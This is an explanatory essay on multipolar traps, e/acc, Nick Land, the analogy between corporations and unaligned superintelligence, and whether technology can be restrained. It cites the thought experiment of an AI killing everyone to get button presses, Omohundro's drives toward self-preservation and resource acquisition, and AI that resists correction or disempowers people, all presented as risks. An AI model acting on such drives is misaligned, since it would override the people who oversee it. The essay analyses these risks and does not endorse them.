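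Cheap AI assistants could give ordinary people more power by checking their contracts, comparing prices and monitoring officials. Their value depends partly on how much AI help the other side has. Trammell describes legal services and marketing as contests, in which people gain by having more than their opponents. A tenant with one AI lawyer may still lose to a landlord with a thousand. He also notes that once both sides have enough legal help, the strength of the evidence may decide the case, and then even a modest assistant would be much better than no lawyer.

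Falling prices would help people who earn very little. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, expect AI to raise productivity so much that prices fall, according to Fortune (2026). If machines could produce a meal for 5 cents, the gardener on 50 cents an hour could buy ten meals with an hour's pay. Cheap machine work would not necessarily make land cheap, though. If an AI company bid for the field where the food was grown to build a data centre, and its bid added $2 to the cost of growing each meal, she would have to work for more than four hours to buy one.

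## Is competitive optimization a benefactor or a trap?

In a competition where firms that hold back lose, a company may outbid farmers for their land without wishing anybody harm. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote the best-known account of such competitions, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), eight years before e/acc began. It describes much the same process that Andreessen and e/acc's founders do, in which many competitors try things, whatever scores highest on some measure spreads, and nobody is in charge. Andreessen thinks this process serves people, but Alexander thinks that, left alone, it will eventually destroy everything they value.

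Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for modern civilization. He thinks imagining a mind at work makes it easier to see that nobody is in control, although he does not believe there is one.

In his account, a multipolar trap is a competition in which people can get ahead by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others must copy them or fail. Once everyone has done it, they rank about where they did before, but all of them are worse off.

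### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's clearest example first appeared in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which Slate Star Codex reposted in 2017. A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month, so together they wipe out their profits. If every owner runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, the water stays clean and each farm earns $700.

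Then an owner called Steve disconnects his filter, and others notice how well he is doing.

| Filters disconnected | Earnings with a filter | Earnings without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Steve saves $300 a month by disconnecting his filter and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299. He would gain the same amount however many of his neighbours had disconnected, so an owner who cares only about profit never has a reason to filter. But Steve's waste also costs the other 999 owners $1 each, so each disconnection reduces the owners' combined profit by $700 a month. Once 301 owners have disconnected, even they earn less than the $700 they started with.

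Steve now proposes a pact to filter their waste. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact falls apart. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. In Alexander's solution, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and forces everyone to filter.

The trap also depends on having many small owners. Each filter is worth $1 a month to every farm on the lake, so an owner of more than 300 farms would gain by running filters on all of them, even if nobody else did. More competitors make the problem worse in this case, although Andreessen recommends competition as protection against monopolies.

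### Four restraints

Most of life is not this bleak, and Alexander gives four reasons why. He then argues that technology could remove each of them.

People have more resources than they need to survive, which lets them pursue art, friendship and other things that don't help them compete. A growing population could use up this surplus. Birth rates in rich countries are now too low for that, but Alexander worries about computer emulations of human minds, which could copy themselves until each one earned barely enough to keep running.

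Competition also runs into physical limits. Even a cruel slave owner gets less work from exhausted people, so he has a reason to let them rest. Alexander imagines him using stimulant drugs to keep them awake and GPS to track them.

Competitors usually have to please somebody, too. Firms need customers and workers, and politicians need votes. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia will avoid practices that would drive away American buyers or local pickers, but it will clear the habitat of a rare bird if neither group minds. If robots picked the coffee, the owner could ignore what local workers want. Politicians with good enough propaganda could win votes without doing much for voters. Kulveit and colleagues predict a similar loss of human influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

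Finally, people coordinate through governments, professional codes, religions and friendships, all of which change people's incentives. Technology can make coordination easier, but it can also let people sell dangerous goods in ways that no authority can trace or stop. And if a superintelligence had more power than everyone else combined, no agreement among people could restrain it.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this list of restraints incomplete. Alexander is also predicting that a trend will reverse. Since 1800, technology has added to people's spare resources much faster than population growth has used them up, and it has given governments better ways to catch polluters. Alexander needs a reason to expect the opposite from now on, and his best one is that future competitors may not be human.

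### The Gardener and its critics

Alexander thinks outside competitors would eventually overwhelm a country that tried to protect what it values by banning dangerous research and controlling its markets. He concludes that the only lasting escape is a "Gardener" over the entire universe, meaning a superintelligent AI that optimizes for human values. He admits that perfect coordination from above risks another Stalin and calls the choice between tyranny and traps "a really hard problem", but by the end of the essay he chooses the Gardener.

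E/acc's supporters see a Gardener, an AI with power over everything, as a tyrant. Verdon objects to a worldwide pause on the grounds that the office enforcing it would attract the people least fit to run it, and that objection applies even more strongly to a Gardener. If its builders got its values slightly wrong, no competitor would be left to show them a better way. The founders' argument that progress needs variety also counts against a Gardener.

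They can add that competition creates the wealth that lets people be kind. The dialogue *meditations on mot* answers Alexander with another Canaanite god, Mot, who stands for famine, drought and the other miseries that come from too little technology. It argues that Alexander blamed the wrong god for most human suffering. The fall in child mortality since 1800 is strong evidence that Mot was worse than Moloch, at least until recently.

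Wealth doesn't remove a trap, though. If each fish farm earned $10,000 a month before pollution, Steve would still gain $299 by disconnecting his filter, and each owner would still end up $700 poorer than if they had all kept filtering. But each would have $9,000 instead of the nothing they were left with before. Filtering would cost Steve about 3% of what he earned in a clean lake, compared with 43% before, so he would need much less goodwill to do it.

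The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares many of Alexander's worries about AI but distrusts his remedy. Alexander openly wants humans, or something that respects them, to rule the universe. Carlsmith points out that people in AI safety fear AI systems partly because those systems might want to rule it too. If such an AI's only fault is its values, then seeking total power is fine for anyone with the right values. People have learned from Stalin and many others to distrust that idea, and have built traditions of individual rights and divided power in response. Carlsmith thinks these lessons are easy to miss in a theory that contains only agents, goals and resources.

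He accepts some control. He thinks the law should forbid people to build biological weapons in their basements, and that governments should act on the reasons for such a law if they also apply to AI. A ban on one kind of weapon involves far less control than a Gardener would have. Alexander's argument also needs the claim that limited measures will always fail in the end.

Alexander is not always so pessimistic. Even in the 2014 essay, he marvels that kindness has survived every competition so far. In his Slate Star Codex fable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), creatures know only the command to kill, consume, multiply and conquer, until another goddess shows them beehives, families and friendship. Bees that work together also multiply well, so competition between groups can favour cooperation within them.

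### Contracts, courts and fishing rights

On the blog Nintil, the pseudonymous writer Artir makes the most detailed case that people can escape these traps without a Gardener. Artir says Alexander assumes that people are 100% selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish.

In the fish-farm example, a little altruism would not be enough by itself. Keeping the filter costs an owner a net $299 a month and saves his neighbours $999 in total. He will keep it out of kindness only if a dollar of theirs is worth at least 30 cents of his own to him. If it were worth 5 cents, he would keep a filter that cost $50 a month but not one that cost $300. A little altruism does more good when it leads people to honour agreements and report cheats.

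Nintil's other remedy is a contract that takes effect only if all thousand owners sign it, after which a court fines anyone who stops filtering. Each owner earns nothing without the contract and $700 with it, so he signs, and the fine then makes cheating unprofitable. The weak point is that every owner has a veto. If one owner refuses to sign until the others each pay him $1 a month, he earns $1,699 and they earn $699. Nintil replies that a court would have to decide whether the holdout had a right to pollute the lake.

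A court that can settle that question and collect the fines looks rather like Alexander's king. Nintil answers that a government claims authority over nearly everything, while a contract covers one problem and leaves people free to handle others differently. The distinction is useful, but in drawing it Nintil concedes that somebody has to enforce the rules.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people have managed such problems. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, who had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. They listed the sites and began drawing lots for them every September. Each boat then moved one site along every day, so everybody had a turn at the good ones. The fishers knew whose turn it was and angrily confronted anyone who took their site, so the rule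 needed few officials to enforce it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he can feed through the winter.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, users who helped write the rules and watched one another, and penalties that started small. She also recorded failures, including two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and Izmir. Successful arrangements sometimes relied on force. A reader of Nintil's reply quoted a description of Port Lameron Harbour in Nova Scotia, where local fishers claimed eleven miles of coast and "actively defend it against outsiders".

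Governments can fail at the same task. Alexander blames the collapse of Canada's northern cod fishery on competition between fishermen and says strict official quotas could have saved it. Canada did set quotas from 1977, but its scientists overestimated the number of fish, and ministers sometimes allowed bigger catches than the scientists advised. The government had to close the fishery in 1992. This supports the economist David Friedman's argument in *David Friedman's Answers to the Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2016) that sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result under governments as well as in markets.

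Ostrom's cases show that people can often solve what theory treats as a trap, provided they know one another and can see who is cheating. The cases offer less hope for slowing competition between countries, such as a race to build AI, because countries have no court they must all obey. Nintil accepts that emulated minds and hostile superintelligence would be much harder problems than fish farms and offers no solution.

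### Land sides with Gnon

Nick Land accepts most of Alexander's description but takes the opposite side. He calls the force Gnon, from the reversed initials of "Nature or Nature's God". *Book review* (jessicata, 2024), which discusses a collection of posts from Land's blog Xenosystems, describes Gnon as whatever decides what exists, regardless of anyone's opinions. In one post, Land writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He means that intelligence and every other complex ability exist because nature killed off the creatures that lacked them, and he expects anyone who escapes this pressure to degenerate.

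The history is roughly right, but it doesn't follow that the killing must continue. When people can find their mistakes by reasoning, as an engineer does when rejecting a bad bridge design on paper, fewer of them need to die.

Alexander says Land followed the argument 99.9% of the way but missed the last step, the orthogonality thesis. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence's only final goal might be making paper clips.

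Land rejects this. He starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal would also seek to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more efficient. Omohundro saw these drives as means to other ends. In a post quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land says that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" because nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a means.

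Even if that is how goals arise, it counts against Land's conclusion. People probably evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplies energy, yet many now drink diet cola, which supplies almost none. They now seek sweetness for its own sake, even when it no longer serves its original purpose. A superintelligence could likewise come to care about something useless.

Land's better argument reworks a thought experiment in which Gandhi, because he opposes killing, refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. Land offers him a different pill, which would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Anyone who refuses it, Land says, trusts something more than intelligence as a guide to doing right. He thinks that position defeats itself, because nobody can defend it without relying on thought. But Gandhi could also ask for a weaker pill, or watch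 what happens to somebody else who takes it.

In the review, jessicata, who once worked at the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is inclined to take Land's pill and agrees that thinking changes people's values, but doesn't think Land has ruled out a superintelligent paper-clip maker. jessicata also notes that both sides use the same evidence: evolution shaped people to spread their genes, and people invented contraception. Land concludes from this that intelligence outgrows the goals that produced it, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, concludes that people will struggle to give an AI goals that last.

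If Land were right, Andreessen would gain little. An AI whose only goal was to become more intelligent could have as much use for the Earth's energy and materials as one whose only goal was to make paper clips.

### Facts and values

Part of the dispute depends on how much decency disadvantages a competitor. Suppose considerate firms grow by 4% a year and ruthless ones by 5%, and each group starts with half the market. After a century, the considerate firms would still have 28% of it, and voters would have had plenty of time to change the rules. After five centuries, they would have less than 1%. A small gap, or customers who reward decency enough to close it, would strengthen e/acc's case. Alexander's case is stronger if the gap is large, or if AI speeds up competition so much that centuries of selection happen in a few years.

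Nintil cites research on air pollution that has not found developing countries relaxing their pollution controls to attract foreign investors, as they should have if competition forced governments to give up whatever they valued. There is some evidence that countries have weakened employment protection to attract those investors. Carlsmith lists another open question, how well agents more intelligent than people would coordinate. If they could make binding agreements easily, they might avoid multipolar traps altogether, though they might also agree to leave people out.

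Such evidence would not settle the dispute with Land. Carlsmith separates the claim that strength leads to good things from the claim that strength is good wherever it leads. If the strongest competitor turned out to be a murderous regime, someone who believes the first claim would change their mind, but someone who believes the second would have to welcome the regime's victory. Carlsmith thinks very few accelerationists would go that far. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2025) makes a related objection, that Land treats an outcome as justified because it is destined to happen.

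The starkest test of these views is a future that Alexander takes from Bostrom, in which machines build a highly advanced civilization but nothing in it is conscious. Alexander regards this as the last and worst sacrifice to Moloch. Beff Jezos and bayeslord would presumably also count it as a failure, since they expect conscious minds to win. Land's argument places nothing above intelligence, so it gives no reason to object.

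## Is capitalism already an unaligned superintelligence?

Land regards capital as an intelligence in the making and welcomes it. Several critics of capitalism describe capital in similar terms but think it is a disaster. In their view, people already live with a superintelligence that has the wrong goals. Some mean individual companies by this, and others mean the market as a whole.

### Companies as slow AI

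Science fiction writers were comparing economies to thinking machines during the Cold War. In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Canavan (2015) discusses a 1967 *Star Trek* episode in which a computer called Vaal provides for all the inhabitants of a peaceful planet until Captain Kirk destroys it to free them. Canavan reads Vaal as a symbol of Soviet planning, but points out that it could equally well represent the market, which no individual controls either.

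Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought there was very little risk of intelligent robots taking over. But he argued that people already share the planet with artificial agents called corporations, whose rights and responsibilities need defining.

A year later, Tim Maly sharpened the comparison in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. He starts with a thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to have people press a button whenever it answers correctly. The AI eventually calculates that it can get more presses by killing everyone and having a machine press the button. Maly suggests that profit is like the button. Companies long earned it mostly by inventing things that improved people's lives, but they may now be powerful enough to earn it by reshaping the world to suit themselves. He admits that he put the argument together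 hastily and that it needs "about a million caveats".

The British novelist Charles Stross (2017) developed the comparison in a talk to a hackers' congress, calling companies "very old, very slow AIs". He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. A company has goals, the law treats it as a person, and it can replace any of its staff, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever its other goals, it must bring in money or go bust. Stross compared this need with the drives for resources and survival that AI safety researchers expect in almost any capable AI. He added that the car industry and the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it kill about 1.25 million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars.

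The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison to criticize people who worry about AI. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) replies that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to ask whether its actions are a good idea. The people who run companies have this ability, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that the technology industry created "a devil in their own image" when it imagined a superintelligence.

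### Prices, wheat and language models

The most developed version comes from Henry Farrell, the political scientist who criticized Andreessen's use of Hayek, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. It began with *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short post on Shalizi's blog, Three-Toed Sloth, in which he writes that the Singularity has already happened and was the Industrial Revolution. He describes two of its products, the modern market and modern bureaucracy, as vast, inhuman systems for processing information. He writes that they have a "drive" to expand but avoids the word "purpose" because he doesn't think they are intelligent in the way people are.

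AI researchers had been joking that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were shoggoths wearing friendly masks. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023), an essay for The Economist, answered that people had lived among shoggoths for centuries in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy, and that language models were a new addition to this group.

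Their 2026 paper *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that all these systems produce coarse-grainings, which are simplified representations that keep some features of a thing and discard the rest. Macaques use a simple one. They exchange signals of submission, so each monkey has a rough idea of who would win a fight without remembering every past fight. Modern societies need such summaries for millions of people at once. A battery maker can learn all it needs to know about lithium mining from a price, an official can learn roughly what kind of household lives at an address from a census category, and a politician can learn roughly what the public thinks from a poll. A language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, and people can use the model to produce new text.

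Every coarse-graining loses information, and somebody usually gains from the loss. The paper takes an example from the historian William Cronon. Grain traders in 19th-century Chicago sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade must be at least 95% clean and sells for $1 a bushel, while the next grade sells for 80 cents. The owner of a grain elevator buys 100 bushels that are 98% clean and 50 that are 89% clean, for $140 in all. The mixture is exactly 95% clean, so he sells all 150 bushels as top grade for $150. He makes $10 without improving any of the wheat, because 98% clean wheat sells for the same price as 95% clean wheat. Midwestern farmers felt they were being robbed but had trouble explaining how.

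Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause disputes of the same kind. Developers train a statistical model to do well on average, and it does worse on unusual cases, often without any sign that its results are unreliable. If a welfare office relied on such a model, a claimant with unusual circumstances might lose money without knowing why.

This version of the claim does not make capitalism a superintelligence. Farrell (2023) argues in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the Economist essay, that neither markets nor language models are "actually intelligent", and that people who call markets giant reasoning machines make the same mistake as people who think a chatbot has a mind.

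Maly's view puts him at odds with e/acc's founders, since *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* praises capitalism as a form of intelligence. In the audio discussion *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff Jezos said that competition and capitalism drive progress and are a "net emergent good". He and Maly describe nearly the same process, but Jezos thinks it is beneficial and Maly thinks it is dangerous. Calling capitalism intelligent can't settle which of them is right, because intelligence is how well a system reaches its goals, not whether those goals are good.

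### Testing the comparison

How closely capitalism resembles a superintelligence depends on the feature in question, and on whether the comparison is with a market or a firm.

| | Market | Single firm | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a goal | No, but profit decides what grows | Mainly profit, with several others | Depends on its training and instructions |
| Acts as one agent | No | Partly | One copy does, but many copies may not |
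| Outperforms people at most mental tasks | No, but excels at coordination | Only at work that many people can share | At many tasks, but not yet at almost all |
| Improves its own design | Slowly, as new firms replace old ones | Rarely | Already helps its developers to do so |
| Resists correction | Only through people who profit from it or depend on it | Often, by lobbying | Might, if it were capable enough |

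A market is an optimization process but not an agent. Its buyers and sellers want different things, and Hayek denied that it had any goals of its own. A firm is more like an agent, but Stross notes that its pursuit of profit competes with its official purpose, its expansion and the wishes of whoever runs it.

AI systems may not have a single fixed goal either. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi point out that an optimizer adjusts a language model during training, but the finished model is not an optimizer. They also cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, who found that models tend to become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning. This is a good objection to treating today's models as paper-clip maximizers, but a weaker reason to think them harmless, because developers now use them as agents for long tasks, and an agent can do a lot of damage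 in pursuit of a temporary goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to the comparison, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, focuses on ability. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can divide up the work. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than find its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov once beat a team drawn from the whole world at chess. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft, so companies are often worse at strategy than their own chief executives. They also can't think any faster than their staff.

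Although Nick Bostrom's term "collective superintelligence" seems to fit companies better, he reserves it for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing human group, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains. Markets are very good at drawing on scattered knowledge to set prices, but they can't prove a theorem or plan a war.

The gap is widest in self-improvement. A company could make better use of what its staff know by setting up an internal prediction market, where employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Arbital observes that very few do, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A company also can't redesign its employees' brains, whereas developers can redesign AI systems, which are software. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

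Companies resist correction, but the people inside them limit how far they go. If a chief executive had a rival murdered, the company would get most of the benefit and he would go to prison. Tobacco companies have behaved ruthlessly, but even their staff would refuse to pursue a goal that required their own deaths. A company also has to deal with people in other companies, in government and among the public who are as intelligent as its managers and think just as fast. A superintelligence might have no equals, and its copies could cooperate perfectly.

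Shalizi points out the same difference in *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023): markets, companies and states "actually run on human beings", while a language model takes in only what people have produced. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI would lose much of this restraint, which is one of the fears in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The comparison between firms and unaligned AI will therefore probably become more accurate as firms use more AI.

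### Does the likeness make AI less dangerous?

Chiang thinks the fear of superintelligence is probably sincere but doesn't reflect a real threat. Scott Alexander replied a month later in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agrees that capitalism and a superintelligence would be alike in one important way, since both are non-human optimizers. So are evolution, which optimizes for reproduction, and politics, which optimizes for getting elected. But he thinks it very odd to treat this likeness as evidence that superintelligence will never exist. A fusion power station would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build such a station.

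Chiang reasons that only capitalism is a real danger, because it exists and superintelligence doesn't. In *Two excellent contemporary writers*, Häggström (2018) calls this a "non sequitur", since something that doesn't exist yet can still be worth preparing for.

Alexander also disputes Chiang's account of where the fear came from. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford and Yudkowsky was a writer, probably living in Chicago, when they developed the theory. Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later. Even if the billionaires had invented it, their motives would not show whether it was true.

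Several commenters on Alexander's post defended Chiang, saying that he was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI only as an illustration. That is a fair account of most of the essay, and its warning about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon doesn't depend on his claims about AI. But he does dismiss the threat from superintelligence, and his technical reasons are weaker now than when he wrote. He noted in 2017 that the methods one program had used to master Go in days were no help with physical tasks such as cooking eggs. In the same month, Stross saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon. Nine years later, AI agents were carrying out long software tasks and helping researchers build better AI.

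Farrell comes close to the same mistake when he says that people who understand markets as shoggoths will "stop worrying about the Singularity". He argues separately that language models have no intentions and so won't rise up against anyone. But in his account markets have no intentions either, and they can still crush the powerless.

A superintelligence could still be worse than a company. Companies think at human speed and depend on human staff, so the fact that people have survived them is weak evidence that people would survive a system that did neither. One of Alexander's readers connected the two dangers better by pointing out that the most likely builders of a superintelligence are companies competing for money, so anything that makes companies less careful also makes AI more dangerous.

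### Bad proxies and the law

The comparison does support the conclusion that institutions can pursue a bad proxy even when everyone inside them knows better. In Alexander's example, Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

Bureaucracies share this failing with capitalism. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls both markets and bureaucracies "slow-AIs", and his cautionary tales include the American use of body counts to measure success in Vietnam. Farrell and Shalizi describe a worse case from Maoist China, where provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The comparison to AI therefore gives no general reason to prefer the state to the market.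 Andreessen could use the Chinese famine as evidence for his case against planning.

It does give some support to general rules, because law has sometimes corrected a bad proxy. Stross points out that four-wheel brakes were optional in the 1930s and that seat belts were not standard in the 1950s. Car makers could profit without either, and he credits regulation with making modern cars much safer. Chiang also calls for regulation, but he ends by hoping that companies will "wake up" and develop insight. Since he argues that capitalism erodes that ability, a law that changes what is profitable seems more likely to work.

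Stross doesn't think the law always works. Regulators often come from the industries they regulate, and they can act very late. The European Union's rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies, the small files used to track them, arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people online. Car safety was easier to regulate because the basic design of cars changed slowly and each crash killed only a few people, so legislators had decades of accidents to learn from.

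## Is technological progress unstoppable?

Laws did not stop people from inventing cars, but they did steer the technology by making cars safer. E/acc's founders and Land nevertheless think that trying to steer technology is futile, because the process is too complex or too fast to control. Technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic, is much older than e/acc, and it alarmed some of the people who developed it.

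### Technology with its own momentum

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a bleak account of technological progress in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used the word "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in offices and armies as well as factories. He argued that technique is self-augmenting, because each advance makes others possible and creates problems that only more technique can solve. Cars, for example, fill a city with traffic, and the city then needs traffic lights and engineers to time them. Nobody plans the overall result, which comes from thousands of small improvements. Ellul thought that once one method is measurably better than another, people no longer really choose between them. But in a later foreword for American readers, he wrote that technique would develop this way only if people failed to assert themselves.

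In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner argued that the technology of production develops in a roughly fixed order. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and technology rarely leaps ahead of existing knowledge; nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. Technology also depends on the skills available. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in ancient times, but a useful one required large iron cylinders that fitted their pistons, and James Watt still had trouble making them in the 18th century.

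Although technologies develop in a fixed order, people can stop before the next step. Heilbroner himself noted that some societies have shown little interest in improving production. Manufacturers in France and England, he wrote, tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method caught on only in the United States, where labour was expensive and the government supported it. He concluded that technology seems to advance by itself mainly in a particular period of history, when markets have freed it and the institutions for guiding it are still "rudimentary".

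The political theorist Langdon Winner critically examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that people build a large system for some purpose, find that it needs particular supplies, skills and laws, and then adjust their goals to keep it running. He called this "reverse adaptation". For example, a space agency that has reached the moon may look for a new mission that will use its rockets. This can make a technology very hard to redirect, but Winner did not think machines had acquired wills of their own. The causes are political, so people could in principle change them.

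Kevin Kelly, who criticized Kurzweil's exponential charts, is much happier about technology's momentum. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he argues that the general forms of technology are inevitable but the details are not. Once people had electricity and wires, somebody was going to invent the telephone, but the iPhone wasn't inevitable. He thinks bans usually just postpone a technology, and that people do better to try new inventions, watch them closely and find good uses for them. His argument counts against prohibition but leaves people plenty of room to influence how technology develops.

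### Inventions with several inventors

The best evidence for inevitability is that people working independently keep inventing the same things. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). It concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. If Alexander Graham Bell had died young, people would still have had telephones, because Elisha Gray's lawyer filed patent papers for a nearly identical device on the day Bell's application was filed in 1876.

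Such lists show that individual inventors are replaceable. They are weaker evidence that people make every invention they could, because the lists can't include inventions that nobody made. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, 264 apples get two or more hands, 368 get one and 368 get none. Duplicate inventions can therefore be common even when many possible inventions go unmade.

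But the men can try again. If each reached once a year, about 135 of the original apples would be left after two years, and seven after five. This supports the determinists as long as many people keep reaching. But the most advanced AI takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, so only a few companies can try to build it, and a government can identify those companies.

### The Mechanize essay

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, has applied this history to AI. Two of its founders, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, wrote the study of explosive growth. *The future of AI is already written* (2025), which they wrote with their co-founder Matthew Barnett, compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The founders point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy independently, after more than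 10,000 years apart. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, first became available around 2020.

Barnett and colleagues expect restraint to fail whenever a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. In the early 19th century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the software spread over the internet and the effort collapsed within five years.

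Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. They had no oxen or horses, but Drago points out that they could have used handcarts. He also calls the argument unfalsifiable, because a determinist can say that a technology people give up never offered a decisive advantage, and that one they adopt late was always going to arrive.

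Drago's objection is fair, but determinists could meet it by judging a technology's advantage before looking at what happened to it. Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues consider the true test, would qualify, since their power was obvious from 1945. The United States could not keep them to itself. But President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them now, although many others could build them. Treaties, alliances and controls on uranium probably kept dozens of governments from acquiring them.

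Governments have a better chance of restricting the training of new frontier models than of controlling models that are already public. Training a frontier model requires chips that only a few factories can make, much as a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. But once a developer has published a model, people can copy it as easily as encryption software.

### What the bicycle shows

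The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged determinism in 1984 with a history of the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual model had an enormous front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it was dangerous. Pinch and Bijker argue that engineering alone could not settle which bicycle was best, because these groups wanted different things. John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem. They changed their minds when bicycles with air tyres began to win races. By the end of the century, the low bicycle with two equal wheels had replaced the high one.

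Determinists can reply that the winning design was both faster and safer, and that people all over the world still ride it. The history shows that different groups affected which design won and how soon, which matters for efforts to change a technology's direction. But no group tried to prevent bicycles altogether, so the history provides little evidence about whether anyone could have.

### Technologies that people held back

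Human cloning may be the clearest case of a technology that people could develop but haven't. Scottish scientists produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method. Dozens of countries ban the cloning of people, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample, but say cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They are right that countries gave up little by not cloning people. A country that cloned its best physicists would have to wait about 25 years for the clones to grow up, whereas a company with better AI can benefit within weeks.

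Supersonic airliners failed mostly because they were expensive to run. Congress stopped funding an American model in 1971, and two years later the US government banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. The British and French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 aircraft entered airline service. The ban kept Concorde off some good routes, though high fuel bills would probably have kept the market small anyway. In 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban. This case has little bearing on AI, because customers are spending more on it every year.

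Governments did stop a profitable technology when they phased out the ozone-destroying chemicals that manufacturers had used in refrigerators and spray cans for decades. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has joined, governments have eliminated almost all of these chemicals. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was in most countries' interest. When scientists detected new illegal emissions in 2018, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again. A few large companies made most of these chemicals, just as a few now build frontier AI. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes that worked nearly as well, while a laboratory that wants AI to do its research has no such substitute for a more capable model.

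Nuclear power stalled in some countries and grew in others. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978 because of rising costs, weaker demand for electricity and stricter regulation. France kept building and eventually got about 70% of its electricity from reactors, and China is now building more reactors than any other country. Barnett and colleagues think Americans could restrain nuclear power because they could burn coal and gas instead. Opponents of an American AI pause fear that other countries would likewise carry on developing AI.

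A pause in biology is a closer parallel to current proposals for AI, because its organizers wanted more time without abandoning the technology. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different species. Researchers largely complied until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following year. Genetic engineering then grew into a large industry. But that industry hardly existed in 1974, so nobody had to give up billions of dollars in sales during the pause.

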